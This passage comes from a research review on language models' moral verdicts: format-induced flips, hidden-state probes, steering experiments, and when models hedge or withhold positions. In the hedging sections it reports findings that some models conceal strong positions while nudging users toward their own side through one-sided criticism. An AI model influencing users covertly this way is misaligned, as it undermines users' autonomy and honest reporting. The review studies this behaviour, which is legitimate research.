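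Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" almost every time "yes" was listed first, whether the question asked about approval or opposition. The size of this effect is uncertain because many replies didn't fit the required format, and only 43% of the planned sets of yes-no questions had a readable answer to every version.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the strongest tendency to affirm, even though it would pass a check that only compares "approve" with "oppose". The tendency persisted when Huang replaced the letters A and B with other symbols. When Huang recast the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the tendency fell from 0.42 to 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, but a bias of 0.29 toward "no" appeared. A researcher should therefore reverse the question in more than one way before calling a verdict stable.

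#### Why the flips occur near a tie

The format mattered most when a model's ratings of the two courses were nearly equal. On dilemmas where the ratings clearly favored one course, both versions of the question usually got the same verdict. Huang describes this pattern with a formula for the probability that the model favors the cost-benefit course:

p = sigmoid((stance ± m) / s)

Here m is the pull of the format, added when "yes" expresses support for that course and subtracted when "no" does. The number s measures how gradually the verdict changes with the stance, so a small s makes verdicts confident even when the stance is weak. With m = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the formula gives:

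| Stance | p when "yes" expresses support | p when "no" expresses support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the model has no preference between the courses, yet it gives a confident verdict when asked each question alone. A confabulated verdict in the strict sense would look like this in a model's answers.

A near-tie alone does not produce a strong pull from the answer word. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 was near a tie on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4 mini on 17, but the answer word pulled Sonnet 4.5 strongly (−0.70) and GPT-5.4 mini hardly at all (0.01). The formula also predicts single cases poorly, so researchers have to test each verdict directly. For ten new dilemmas, it predicted an average word pull of −0.44 in Claude Haiku 4.5, close to the observed −0.49, but its predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only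 weakly with the results (0.20).

Huang found that confident verdicts can depend on the format but did not use probes, so the study leaves open whether a probe would be uncertain in those cases.

#### What longer reasoning changes

Reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's format bias. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the effect of position, but the effect of the answer word remained. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the total format bias stayed the same while the tendency to affirm fell by about half. We can't tell how much a model reasoned from the effort setting alone. On low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls.

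Reasoning can also make a verdict more confident without strengthening the stance behind it. It roughly halved s in two open-weight models that Huang examined separately. In one of them, Qwen3.6-35B, s fell from 0.27 to 0.145. Ignoring format effects, that drop would raise the verdict probability for a stance of 0.3 from 0.75 to 0.89. If a probe reads 0.6 for the same side, the verdict may just be a sharpened version of a weak preference. Such a verdict would meet the working definition of a confabulated verdict but not the strict one.

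### Stated confidence and output probabilities

A model can also state its confidence as a number, which may not match the probabilities behind its answer. Qi and Lerman (2026) compared the two in *Confident but Conflicted*, but their 12 items are all health claims, not moral ones. Examples include the claims that 5G networks damage human DNA and that a ketogenic diet makes counting calories largely obsolete.

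The models rated their agreement with each claim on a seven-point scale and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. For two open-weight models, the researchers also computed the entropy H of the output probabilities for the seven ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They defined a gap:

gap = stated confidence − (1 − H)

A stated confidence of 0.9 with an entropy of 0.6 gives a gap of 0.5, so the model's stated confidence is higher than its probabilities indicate.

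Qi and Lerman then presented counterclaims, attributed to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and measured how far the ratings moved relative to the strength of the source and evidence. In Qwen3.5-9B, larger gaps went with larger movements, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. In Llama-3.3-70B, the gap was unrelated to movement (a correlation of 0.04), while the change in entropy correlated with movement at 0.19.

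Even these weak correlations are fragile. The 192 combinations of claim, source and evidence come from only 12 claims, so they are not independent. Qwen's correlation was positive for overstated claims (0.45) and negative for clearly false ones (−0.41). Part of the gap comes from the measurement, because Qwen's entropy stayed near 0.36 even on false claims it firmly rejected. With a stated confidence of 0.95, such a rejection would have a gap of 0.31 without any indecision.

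The study calculates "internal uncertainty" from output probabilities, so it does not show what a probe of the hidden states would find. For moral research, it is mostly useful as a guide to measuring confidence. A verdict should count as confident when its probability is high and stays high across question forms, rather than when the model describes it as confident.

### When the probe misses what the model encodes

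A probe can also be uncertain because the information is in a form it cannot read. Suppose one direction in the hidden state encodes whether an act is a reward or a punishment, and another encodes whether the person receiving it behaved well or badly. Rewarding good behavior and punishing bad behavior are acceptable, and the other two combinations are wrong. If the two directions are independent, the best a linear probe can do is score all four combinations at about 0.5, since neither feature alone predicts whether the act is acceptable. A small neural network could combine the features and classify every case correctly.

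Liu and colleagues tested only linear probes and suspected that their models encoded some information non-linearly. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They trained small neural networks and linear probes on the hidden states of three models with two to three billion parameters. On trivia questions, the networks reached AUCs of 0.69 to 0.76, which was 0.05 to 0.10 above the best linear probe for each model. The networks also outperformed the linear probes in five of six tests on other datasets.

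The design may have favored the networks. The researchers added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes to predict whether this word matched the answer's correctness. Like the reward example, this target depends on a combination of two features, here the added word and the answer's correctness. A linear probe could fail to predict it even if the model encodes correctness itself along a single direction. Bhandari and colleagues also cite work that found one direction sufficient. For moral verdicts, both kinds of probe should be trained to predict the human label directly.

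A more powerful probe can more easily learn the task itself, which is why *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* used linear probes. If a neural network probe is confident where a linear probe was not, researchers should therefore check that it fails when trained on random labels and clearly outperforms a classifier that sees only the text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) required a margin of at least 10 percentage points over such a classifier for one of its moral datasets.

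Reading a second layer is a simpler check. Liga and colleagues found that the preference for the better version of a pair forms at a later layer when the prompt contains the word "morally". The layer was about the same for moral and other norms. If a probe's layer was chosen on prompts without the word, the probe may read the hidden state before the preference has formed on prompts that contain it, which would explain its uncertainty.

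If a calibrated network or a probe at another layer gives a confident score that matches the verdict, the first probe probably missed the signal. If that score instead confidently matches the opposite verdict, the case is a confident contradiction. If all the probes stay near 0.5 on these cases but work well on similar ones, confabulation becomes more plausible. The researcher should choose the layer and probe type on separate cases, so that a confident score is not just due to chance.

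On contested cases, at least one probe should predict the model's own choice, averaged over balanced question forms. A probe that predicts human labels may be uncertain only because people disagree. If a probe that predicts the model's own choice is confident, the hidden state contains a basis for the verdict, even if the public is evenly split.

### Clear cases and contested cases

The category for factual questions applies almost unchanged to clear moral cases. When nearly everyone calls an act wrong, a confident verdict of "acceptable" counts as an error, and if the probe is uncertain, the verdict is confabulated. Verdicts that depend on the question format should be rare here if models usually have a firm stance on clear cases, although Huang tested only dilemmas. A probe that is uncertain about a clear case may also be unreliable, because a good probe trained on human labels should be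 confident there. Its training data may not have included that kind of scenario.

Confident verdicts on contested cases are too common to be informative on their own. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models almost never expressed indecision about who should receive a donated kidney, even when the task allowed it, while people often did.

Many of these confident verdicts also seem stable. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues found most models uncertain on the high-ambiguity MoralChoice dilemmas, but Sauter and Schirmer found newer models more decisive. For many of these newer models, the median probability of breaking the moral rule was below 0.25, averaged over three question forms and both option orders. With an average that low, the verdict can completely reverse in at most one of the six versions.

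Such verdicts may still be overconfident. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models' explanations draw on a narrower range of moral values than people's do, whether or not people disagree about the dilemma. A model that consistently applies one value will score badly against split human labels, but it is not confabulating in the strict sense. On contested cases, a model confabulates in that sense only if its verdict flips with the question format and a probe for its own choice is uncertain. No published study seems to have measured both together on moral questions.

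## Hedged or withheld verdicts when the probe is confident

Suppose a probe gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.9 for an executive who secretly reads a competitor's confidential plans, but the model replies that the answer depends on the circumstances. The model may favor one side whenever it has to choose but leave this out of its reply, it may barely favor either side, or it may be accurately reporting that people are divided.

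These possibilities can overlap, because whether a report is fair depends on how people judge the case. A model that picks "unacceptable" every time it has to choose may still describe an evenly split dilemma accurately. Three further measurements help to tell the meanings apart:

| What the hedge is | Forced choice | Probe for the model's own choice | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A position held but not stated | Same side in every question form | Confident | Any |
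| A weak position | Barely favors a side, or changes with the wording | Uncertain | Any |
| A fair report that people are divided | Any | Any | Split |

A confident probe for human labels is compatible with every row, because the hidden state can contain information about people's judgments that the model doesn't use.

### Which replies count as hedges

The number of replies counted as hedged depends on how researchers classify refusals. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) analyzes 1,000 GPT-4o replies to a trolley problem. Of these, 303 were a clear yes and 207 a clear no. A strict classifier counted 436 of the rest as refusals and 54 as non-committal, while a looser one counted 137 as refusals and 353 as non-committal. The 299 replies they classified differently open with the language of a refusal but then discuss the dilemma.

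Refusals and non-committal replies total 490 with either classifier. But the total does not distinguish a model that declines to discuss a dilemma from one that explains both sides, so a study should report the two counts separately.

### Two models with the same hedging rate

Pradhan and colleagues provide the best evidence that similar hedges can have different causes. They wrote or adapted 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. The moral dilemmas come from the high-ambiguity half of MoralChoice. Each question has two opposing one-sentence answers, and the researchers put it to six models in four ways:

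- **Forced choice:** The model has to come down on one side. Six samples establish the model's own side.
- **Advocacy:** The model has to argue for a given side.
- **Hypothetical:** The user has been asked the question, leans toward one side and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** The user faces the decision personally, leans toward one side and wants the same help.

For the last three, the researchers sampled three replies for each side, and two judge models scored them from −4 to +4, with positive scores favoring the model's own side. The average of the scores for the two opposite leans is the model's "own influence", and half the difference between them is its "ask influence". A model that always follows the user has an ask influence of 4 and an own influence of 0, while a model that always pushes its own side has an ask influence of 0 and an own influence of 4.

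One pair of replies shows how a hedge can mislead. Claude Sonnet 5's own side was that asking a friend how much rent they pay is acceptable. When the user leaned toward "not acceptable", the model called the matter "genuinely context-dependent" but then suggested that the user's view was too absolute, and the judges scored the reply +2.0. When the user leaned toward "acceptable", the reply scored +1.5. Own influence for this pair is 1.75 and ask influence is −0.25, so the model pushed its own side whichever way the user leaned.

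All six models could set their own side aside when asked to argue a case. In advocacy, ask influence averaged 3.87 and own influence was near zero. The models behaved very differently when a user wanted help thinking through a question of public policy:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
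| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Sonnet and Muse look nearly identical in how often they withhold a verdict and how little their replies lean. But when forced to choose on the same policy questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% and Sonnet on 4%. Muse never stated a view as its own in 282 scored policy replies. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse conceals strong positions, whereas the positions Sonnet withholds are weak.

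The contrast is convincing, but "conceals" is a stronger claim than the data support. A model trained to give no opinions on policy would produce the same numbers. The prompt also asked only for help thinking, so a reply with no verdict may be what the user requested. Grok's 3% shows that the prompt doesn't prevent a verdict, though it may encourage hedging in the other models.

Sonnet's positions may also be firmer than the 4% suggests. The judges scored the strength of each forced choice by how strongly the reply supported the chosen side, and Sonnet's average of 1.96 corresponds to moderate support. A model that picks the same side in all six samples but adds many caveats would get a low score. Counting how often the six samples agree would distinguish a cautious style from a weak preference.

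The figures for withheld verdicts cover public policy, where the models pushed their own views least. On moral questions, every model pushed its views more than four times as hard, so the 88% rate on policy doesn't show how often these models withhold moral verdicts. One possible reason for the difference is that developers publicly test their models for political bias, while Pradhan and colleagues found no comparable evaluation of moral advice.

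A reply can also influence the user without stating the model's view. Across all subjects and models, hypothetical replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16% when the user leaned with it. Only 15% of the critical replies also stated a view as the model's own. Sonnet was the exception, at 42%. Researchers should therefore record separately whether a reply reaches a verdict, whether it leans to one side, and whether it states an opinion.

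#### What models do when they may abstain

Pradhan and colleagues had to infer weak positions from forced choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested them more directly by letting 24 models decline to choose. The models compared pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, drawn from a set of 16, and could answer "equal preference" or "depends". They gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. With forced choices, each of those answers would have counted as a preference.

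The researchers then ranked the values by the models' remaining answers and compared this ranking with one from forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model also had to choose in the abstract comparisons, and about 0.7 when it could abstain from them. If the abstentions had hidden strong preferences, leaving out those comparisons would have removed useful information and probably lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that many of the abstentions reflected weak preferences.

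This evidence concerns rankings of values, so it can't show what a hedge on a particular dilemma means. "Depends" is also a sensible answer to the abstract question of whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many models gave them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

### What the probes and steering add

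Pradhan and colleagues could examine hidden states only in Ministral, Muse and Qwen, the three open-weight models. They trained linear probes to predict whether the side in the prompt was the one the model would choose for itself. The prediction and the prompt together give the model's own side. For example, if the user leans toward canceling student debt and the probe predicts disagreement, the model's own side is to reject cancellation.

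The probes found similar directions for different ways of asking. Probes trained on some subjects also worked on another, but the directions differed between subjects. So there may be no single "own opinion" direction that a researcher could fit on policy questions and apply unchanged to moral ones.

The probe identified Ministral's own side on policy questions with 88% accuracy, even though its replies followed the user's lean. But Ministral mostly gave the user a verdict, so this isn't evidence about hedging. Muse is a better place to look for an unstated position, but its probe was the weakest. Used to detect disagreement with the user, Muse's probe caught 51% of the disagreements and wrongly flagged 34% of the agreements, even on data it had been fitted to. Ministral's caught 77% and wrongly flagged 26%. The researchers could not access Sonnet's hidden states. The study therefore establishes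 confident positions and withheld verdicts separately, but not a set of cases in which a model hedged while a reliable probe was confident.

#### Testing whether replies depend on the position

To test whether a model's position affects its replies, the researchers steered the hidden states at two layers, throughout the prompt and the reply. At every token they added

−y · k · Δ · d

The unit vector d points from the model's average hidden state when it disagrees with the prompt's side to its average hidden state when it agrees. Δ is the distance between those two averages along d. y is +1 if the model agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't, so the push always goes against the model's own side. The dose k was 3 at full strength and 1.5 at half strength. If the averages are 2 units apart, the full dose moves the hidden state by 6 units.

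In the hypothetical conversations, the full dose lowered Qwen's average score from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies switched to the opposite side. Ministral's replies also reversed, and half doses had intermediate effects. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at the full dose, so the half dose, which left 96% usable, gives better evidence for that model. Pushing equally hard in a random direction changed little.

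Steering only the conversations in which the model disagreed with the user made the replies follow the user more closely on moral questions. In advocacy, where the models were already arguing their assigned side, they still argued it at nearly full strength under the same steering. Pradhan and colleagues infer that the models compute in every setting whether they agree, but that training determines how much this affects each kind of reply.

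There are two reasons for caution. First, deleting the direction, instead of pushing along it, left the replies unchanged. The researchers suggest that the model stores the same information in several places. That may be right, but then the experiment shows what a large push can do, not that the replies normally depend on this direction. Second, even the half dose is one and a half times the natural gap between agreement and disagreement.

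The second problem matters more for hedges. Muse shows strong preferences when forced to choose but states no opinions, and steering barely changed its answers to the moral questions. The best evidence that it has unstated positions therefore comes from its behavior. A more direct test would be to steer Muse on the policy questions and count how many replies then give a verdict.

The researchers collected no human answers to the 220 questions, so the probes also can't show whether their predictions or Muse's written replies are closer to what people think. If a probe predicts that Muse would reject debt cancellation and Muse writes a balanced reply, the reply could still match a divided public better. The study used one English template for each way of asking, and the user always leaned toward a side, so the results may differ for people who ask with an open mind.

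### Hedging on human rights

A hedge is harder to defend as a fair report when nearly everyone accepts one answer, at least in principle. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) studied one such subject, human rights, by asking seven models about 205 national and stateless ethnic groups. Their 23 questions came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included whether a group should have the right to a fair hearing.

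The researchers measured hedging and non-affirmation. A reply hedges if it mentions an opposing view without firmly refuting it, even if it plays the view down. Remarks about how well a country protects the right in practice do not count as hedges. A reply is non-affirming if it doesn't amount to a yes.

Hedging and failing to affirm a right often occurred separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups but failed to affirm a right for only 2.4%, so most of its hedges must have accompanied a yes. GPT-4.1 mini hedged for 3.4% and failed to affirm for 11.1%. A hedged reply that affirms a right but includes an objection still contains a verdict that researchers can compare with a probe.

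Hedging depended on both the right and the group. No model hedged about slavery or torture, and on average models hedged most about the right to take part in elections. In one example, a model clearly affirmed one group's right to return to its country but gave arguments on both sides when asked about another group. Starting the question with "Given their history" made every model hedge more often.

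Javed and colleagues found a statistically significant link between hedging and the group in four of the seven models. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is strong, but some of the others depend on very little data. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged for about five groups (2.4%), and the chi-squared test the researchers used is unreliable with so few cases.

General uncertainty about a right, such as the right of return, would affect all groups alike, so it can't explain the variation between groups. The models may instead be reproducing real political disputes about particular groups. A hedge could then be an accurate description of what people argue but a wrong answer to whether a group should have the right. Javed and colleagues judge the replies by the declaration, which applies to everyone, and not by a survey, so their results show where hedging departs from a shared norm but not whether it matches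 human labels.

The researchers also tried to reduce hedging and non-affirmation in Mistral-7B. Steering the model away from the group's identity reduced both overall. Removing the direction for the group's identity made the replies worse and left the model unable to recall some countries' capitals. Because the removal damaged unrelated knowledge, its failure is weak evidence about where hedges come from.

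Training may push models both toward hedging and away from it. Javed and colleagues suggest that hedging could be a side effect of rewarding replies that many different raters consider harmless. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that preference training penalizes non-committal replies, which would explain why newer models, especially those from OpenAI and Anthropic, are so decisive on MoralChoice dilemmas. Neither group tested its explanation. Both explanations could be right, since the first concerns open-ended replies about politically sensitive groups and the second concerns choices between two actions.

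### Kidney allocation, where people hesitate more than models

A model can also differ from people by hedging too little. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compares people with nine models from 2024 and 2025 on who should receive a single available kidney. The descriptions of the two patients give their age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In one version, respondents could flip a coin instead of choosing.

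Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least decisive model, flipped the coin much less often than people did. The researchers replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference for a few models, including Haiku, but indecision remained rare.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open-weight models on 3,960 human decisions. These models had never chosen the coin flip before, but afterward they chose it often. In more than 60% of those cases, the person had chosen a patient. When the person had chosen the coin flip, the models did not choose it more than 75% of the time.

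This result sounds worse than it is, because the prompt described the patients but not the person deciding, and people disagree about when to flip a coin. If people flip in 30% of decisions regardless of the patients, 70% of the model's flips will be in decisions where the person chose a patient, however well the model has learned the overall rate. A fairer test would compare, for each pair of patients, how often the model flips with the share of people who do.

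The human data come from McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, who also studied what a coin flip means. In a first survey, 62 people could flip a coin on 15 pairs of patients and another 60 had to choose. The first group flipped in 30% of their decisions. The following figures are for one pair:

| | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the other patient | Flipped a coin |
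|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 54 (90%) | 6 (10%) | (not offered) |
| Could flip a coin | 22 (35%) | 5 (8%) | 35 (56%) |

If the people who flipped had no preference, they should split evenly when forced to choose. An even split of the 35 flips would give the more popular patient about 64% of the votes, but that patient got 90% in the group that had to choose. Many of the people who flipped probably leaned toward one patient but preferred not to act on it. Human indecision can therefore hide a preference, as a model's hedge can.

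In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for each person's flips. Among the 106 people who flipped at least once, the simplest explanation, that people flip when the patients seem about equally deserving, fitted best for 29. The explanation that people flip when both patients seem highly deserving fitted best for another 22. No explanation fitted most people, so even a model that hedges as often as people do may hedge for different reasons.

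### When a hedge matches people better than the probe

On a question with two possible labels, a simple rule shows when an even-handed answer is closer to people than a confident probe. Suppose the hedge counts as 0.5, the probe gives q and a share s of people choose the same side as the probe. The average squared error of a prediction p is

(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The second term is the same for both predictions, so the one closer to s is better. The hedge is better whenever s is below the midpoint between 0.5 and q, which is 0.7 for a probe score of 0.9 and 0.65 for a score of 0.8. Under log loss, the threshold for a score of 0.9 is about 0.73, as calculated earlier.

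Real dilemmas fall on both sides of these thresholds. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* collected as many verdicts from each model as from humans on each of 1,618 Reddit dilemmas, then measured the gap between the share of model verdicts and the share of human verdicts that were "acceptable". On the dilemmas that divided people most, the average gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same answer nearly every time they were asked about a dilemma, usually "acceptable".

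When the majority is below 60%, a prediction of 0.5 is off by less than 0.1, so hedging on every divided dilemma would have matched people much better than these models did. But the same prediction is off by 0.4 or more when at least 90% of people agree, so a model has to hedge selectively to match people on both kinds of dilemma. The study had no probes, but a probe as confident as the models' verdicts would also match people poorly on divided dilemmas.

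Treating a written hedge as 0.5 is a strong assumption, because a model that writes "It depends" might expect people to split 50 to 50 or 80 to 20. Researchers can separately ask the model what share of people would call the act wrong and compare its estimate with the labels. If the estimate is accurate and the model also consistently picks one side when forced to choose, its hedge fairly reports disagreement among people but leaves its own position unstated.

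The comparison also changes if people may abstain. For the pair of patients in the survey, a probe fitted to forced choices should give the more popular patient about 0.9, which is right for people who have to choose. When people can choose to flip a coin instead, the coin flip is the most common answer, so a model that hedges agrees with more people than one that picks either patient. A researcher who lets the model hedge should therefore give people the same option when collecting the labels.

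## Moral questions that give mixed internal signals

On a disputed moral question, a model's hidden states may give conflicting readings. Suppose an employee breaks a promise to a colleague in order to help a stranger. A probe trained on questions about duties might give "acceptable" a probability of 0.2, while one trained on questions about welfare gives it 0.8. A single probe could also give both scores if the researcher changes the prompt around the question. The internal signal is then mixed, and any verdict will contradict at least one reading.

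Mixed signals differ from heterogeneity, where the probe is more accurate on some kinds of cases and the verdict is more accurate on others. Under heterogeneity, every case can have one clear probe score, and a researcher only has to learn whether to rely on the probe or the verdict for each kind. When internal readings conflict, the researcher first has to find out what each one measures.

### Five probes for five kinds of moral question

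Xu and colleagues studied conflicts between probes in six models with four to 72 billion parameters. They fitted one probe to each part of ETHICS, and each part had its own question:

| Part of ETHICS | Question in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Deontology | Given this excuse, should the scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations, A or B, is preferable? |
| Virtue | Does this behavior reflect this trait? |
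| Justice | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? |

They then ran each probe on the other four parts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue cases, but the commonsense probe did no better than guessing on the justice cases. They argue that if the model placed everything on one scale from bad to good, every probe should transfer about equally well. They conclude that models represent the five frameworks in distinct but overlapping ways.

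The different questions could also explain the uneven transfer. A cruel act reflects the trait "cruel", so the correct answer to the virtue question is "yes" even though the act is bad. A probe that detected good and bad perfectly would get such cases wrong.

Other evidence suggests that much of the processing is shared. For example, Liga and colleagues found attention heads that serve both moral and non-moral judgments. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports partial separation between six moral systems in 13 models. Each system has its own direction within a small shared subspace, but the directions can substitute for one another when researchers intervene on them.

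### The conflict score

To measure conflict within a case, Xu and colleagues compared the deontology probe's score, p_d, with the utilitarian probe's score, p_u:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here c_d and c_u are the two probes' confidences, each calculated as 2|p − 0.5|. The formula multiplies the gap between the scores by the confidence of the less certain probe, so a case scores high only if the probes differ widely and both are confident. Some invented scores show how it behaves:

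| p_d | p_u | Gap | Lower confidence | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In the last row, both probes are above 0.5, yet the case scores higher than the two above it, where the probes are on opposite sides of 0.5. Two probes on the same side can produce a score as high as 0.125 (with 1.0 and 0.75), so only scores above 0.125 guarantee that the probes are on opposite sides.

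Xu and colleagues expected models to answer less consistently when the probes conflict. They sampled cases from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores and had each model answer every case ten times, with a sampling setting that makes answers more varied. They then computed the entropy of the ten choices. Cases with more conflict had higher entropy in all three models tested:

| Model | Cases | Correlation | 95% interval |
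|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

The correlations are statistically significant, but conflict accounts for only 8 to 13% of the variation in entropy. This figure may be an overestimate, because leaving out the middle half of the cases tends to inflate a correlation. The samples for Mistral and Llama also shrank from 200 cases to 62 when the researchers removed those without valid choices. They report that under 5% of answers were unreadable, which doesn't easily explain so large a loss.

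The conflict score is only moderately stable. When the researchers refitted the probes for Llama on resampled training data, the scores from different refits correlated at about 0.76. The set of cases in the lowest-scoring quarter changed more. At the reported overlap, two lists of 100 low-conflict cases would share only about 45.

A more basic problem is that p_d and p_u measure different things. The utilitarian probe predicts which of two situations, randomly labeled A and B, is more pleasant. The deontology probe gives a yes or no about a single scenario. A p_d of 0.9 and a p_u of 0.2 therefore don't mean that duty favors an act and welfare counts against it. Each ETHICS case also belongs to only one part of the dataset, so at least one of the two probes is always applied to a type of question it wasn't trained on. The transfer tests showed that probes still give confident scores on such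 questions, even when they are wrong.

### What the researchers' own checks found

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further tests that weakened their interpretation, and they report them in full.

In the rewording test mentioned earlier, the probes' scores before and after rewording correlated only weakly, so a conflict between two probes might disappear if someone reworded the story.

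This affects the transfer results too. Xu and colleagues argue that probes relying on superficial cues would transfer evenly. That is true only if all parts share the same cues. If each part has its own stock phrases, such probes would transfer badly between some parts and better between parts with similar wording.

The steering test shifted the models' preference between A and B but did not improve their ethical accuracy. This would happen if the probe had partly learned to detect an answer's position. The experiment does not support the idea that duty and welfare compete inside the model to determine the answer.

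The third check concerns difficulty, which the researchers had not controlled for. A hard or ambiguous case could confuse the probes and make the answers unstable without either affecting the other. The standard correction is a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between conflict and entropy, and difficulty correlates with them at a and b, the correlation that remains is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

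For Mistral, the correlation between conflict and entropy is 0.362. If difficulty correlated at 0.5 with both, the correlation left after controlling for difficulty would be 0.15. If it correlated at 0.6 with both, almost none would be left. Nobody knows how strongly difficulty correlates with conflict and entropy in these cases, but such values are plausible.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide evidence that difficulty depends largely on the dilemma rather than on the model. When one reasoning model stopped to check its work on a Reddit dilemma, other models did so on the same dilemma 85% of the time. The models agreed on the verdict only 25% of the time on dilemmas that triggered a lot of checking, compared with 82% on the others. Disagreement among other models could therefore serve as a measure of difficulty. If probe conflict still predicts a model's instability after correcting for that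 measure and for the model's own output entropy, it provides information that those two measures don't.

### Directions named after ethical theories

Even if two probes measured the same thing, their names might be misleading. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested whether a direction named after an ethical theory is specific to that theory. Weilun Xu is the first author of both studies.

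The researchers gave three models with seven to nine billion parameters a set of moral dilemmas, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to apply Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows. They used the average change in the hidden state as the Kantian vector and built a utilitarian vector in the same way. They then used each vector to steer the models on new dilemmas. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory.

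Asking for a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, but the Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores in much the same way. At the strongest dose in the main experiment, the two vectors' results differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on either score, and some pairs of responses were identical word for word. Only 5 to 8% of a vector's squared length distinguished the two theories. Most of the rest matched a general request to apply some ethical framework.

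Xu and Sun warn that a probe for one disposition can also respond to related dispositions. They tested vectors built from instructions, not the ETHICS probes, so their work gives a reason to check those probes but doesn't show that they have this problem. A researcher could check a deontology probe by running it on cases where a rule and the consequences favor different acts. If its score follows the consequences as often as the rule, the probe is mislabeled.

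*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used cases of that kind and reports a clearer separation, with one direction for whether a question is framed in terms of rules or consequences and another for whether the judgment is permissive or prohibitive. Steering along the framing direction corrected errors on rule-framed questions and left judgments on consequence-framed ones unchanged, whereas steering failed in the ETHICS study. But Xu and Sun point out that the experiment had no competing framing as a control, so the effect might not be specific to rules.

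### Dilemmas are not sums of their values

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that when a dilemma sets care against authority, separate readings for care and authority predict only to a small extent how the model represents the dilemma.

The study covers three small models without instruction training. Reblitz-Richardson fitted six probes, each separating sentences about one value (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity) from matched neutral sentences, and another 15 that did the same for dilemmas, one for each pair of values. In a dilemma between care and authority, for example, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain.

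Two value directions span a plane. The study measures how much of a dilemma's direction d, a vector of length 1, lies in the plane of its two values:

S = (length of the projection of d onto the plane)²

A score of 1 means d lies entirely in the plane, and 0 means it is perpendicular to the plane. The average peak score in the main model was 0.118, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between d and the plane. Planes spanned by two unrelated values gave 0.044. The dilemma directions overlapped with their own values 2.7 times as much as with unrelated ones, but about 88% of each direction lay outside the plane. The two values contributed nearly equally to the part inside it.

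Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model representing the tension between values instead of a judgment it has already made. The probes can't establish that, because they only separate moral text from neutral text. A model that had firmly sided with the nurse could produce the same directions. Much of the unexplained 88% may also reflect writing style, which the paper suggests is a likely source, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the single-value sentences are plain statements.

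The dataset is also small, with 20 pairs of texts per dilemma type, about four of which are for testing. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the average of a care score and an authority score as the model's view of a dilemma.

The readings can also change as a model reasons. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, three large models worked through moral cases in four steps, and a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58% of the time. It most often had only about 35 points, so a modest change in emphasis could count as a switch.

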